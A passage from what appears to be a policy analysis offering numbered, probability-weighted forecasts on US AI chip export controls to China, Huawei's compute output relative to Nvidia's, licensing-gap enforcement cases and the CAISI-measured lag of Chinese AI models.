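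3. Through December 31, 2028, the government will not approve the sale to China of any AI chip with a TPP above 21,000, the current limit for case-by-case review. Likelihood: 60 percent. The 18-month ban in the defense bill would cover most of the period if it passes, but the president could approve sales after it expires, and Blackwell chips will look old by then. One approved license would refute it.

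The other three are about how much the rules do:

4. Huawei will produce less than 10 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2027. Likelihood: 90 percent. Memory and lithography both limit its output, and Nvidia is growing too. An estimate of 10 percent or more from Epoch AI, or from a similar group that publishes its method, would refute it.
5. By December 31, 2027, prosecutors, BIS or a major newspaper will have identified a Chinese company that used more than 12 million TPP in a foreign data center without a required license after the grace period ended in February. Likelihood: 75 percent. Every earlier version of the chip rules had a gap of this size, and splitting work among unrelated operators is an obvious way to try. If no such case is public by then, either the rule is working better than its predecessors or nobody is looking, and the forecast fails in both cases.
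6. The last comparison that CAISI, the government's AI testing office, publishes in 2027 will put the best Chinese model between six and eighteen months behind the American frontier. Likelihood: 65 percent. The lag was about eight months in April 2026, and China's stock of foreign memory is running out, but distillation should keep its developers from falling very far behind. A lag under six months would support the critics who say that hardware no longer decides the quality of models. A lag over eighteen months would mean that McGuire was right about the controls biting harder with time.
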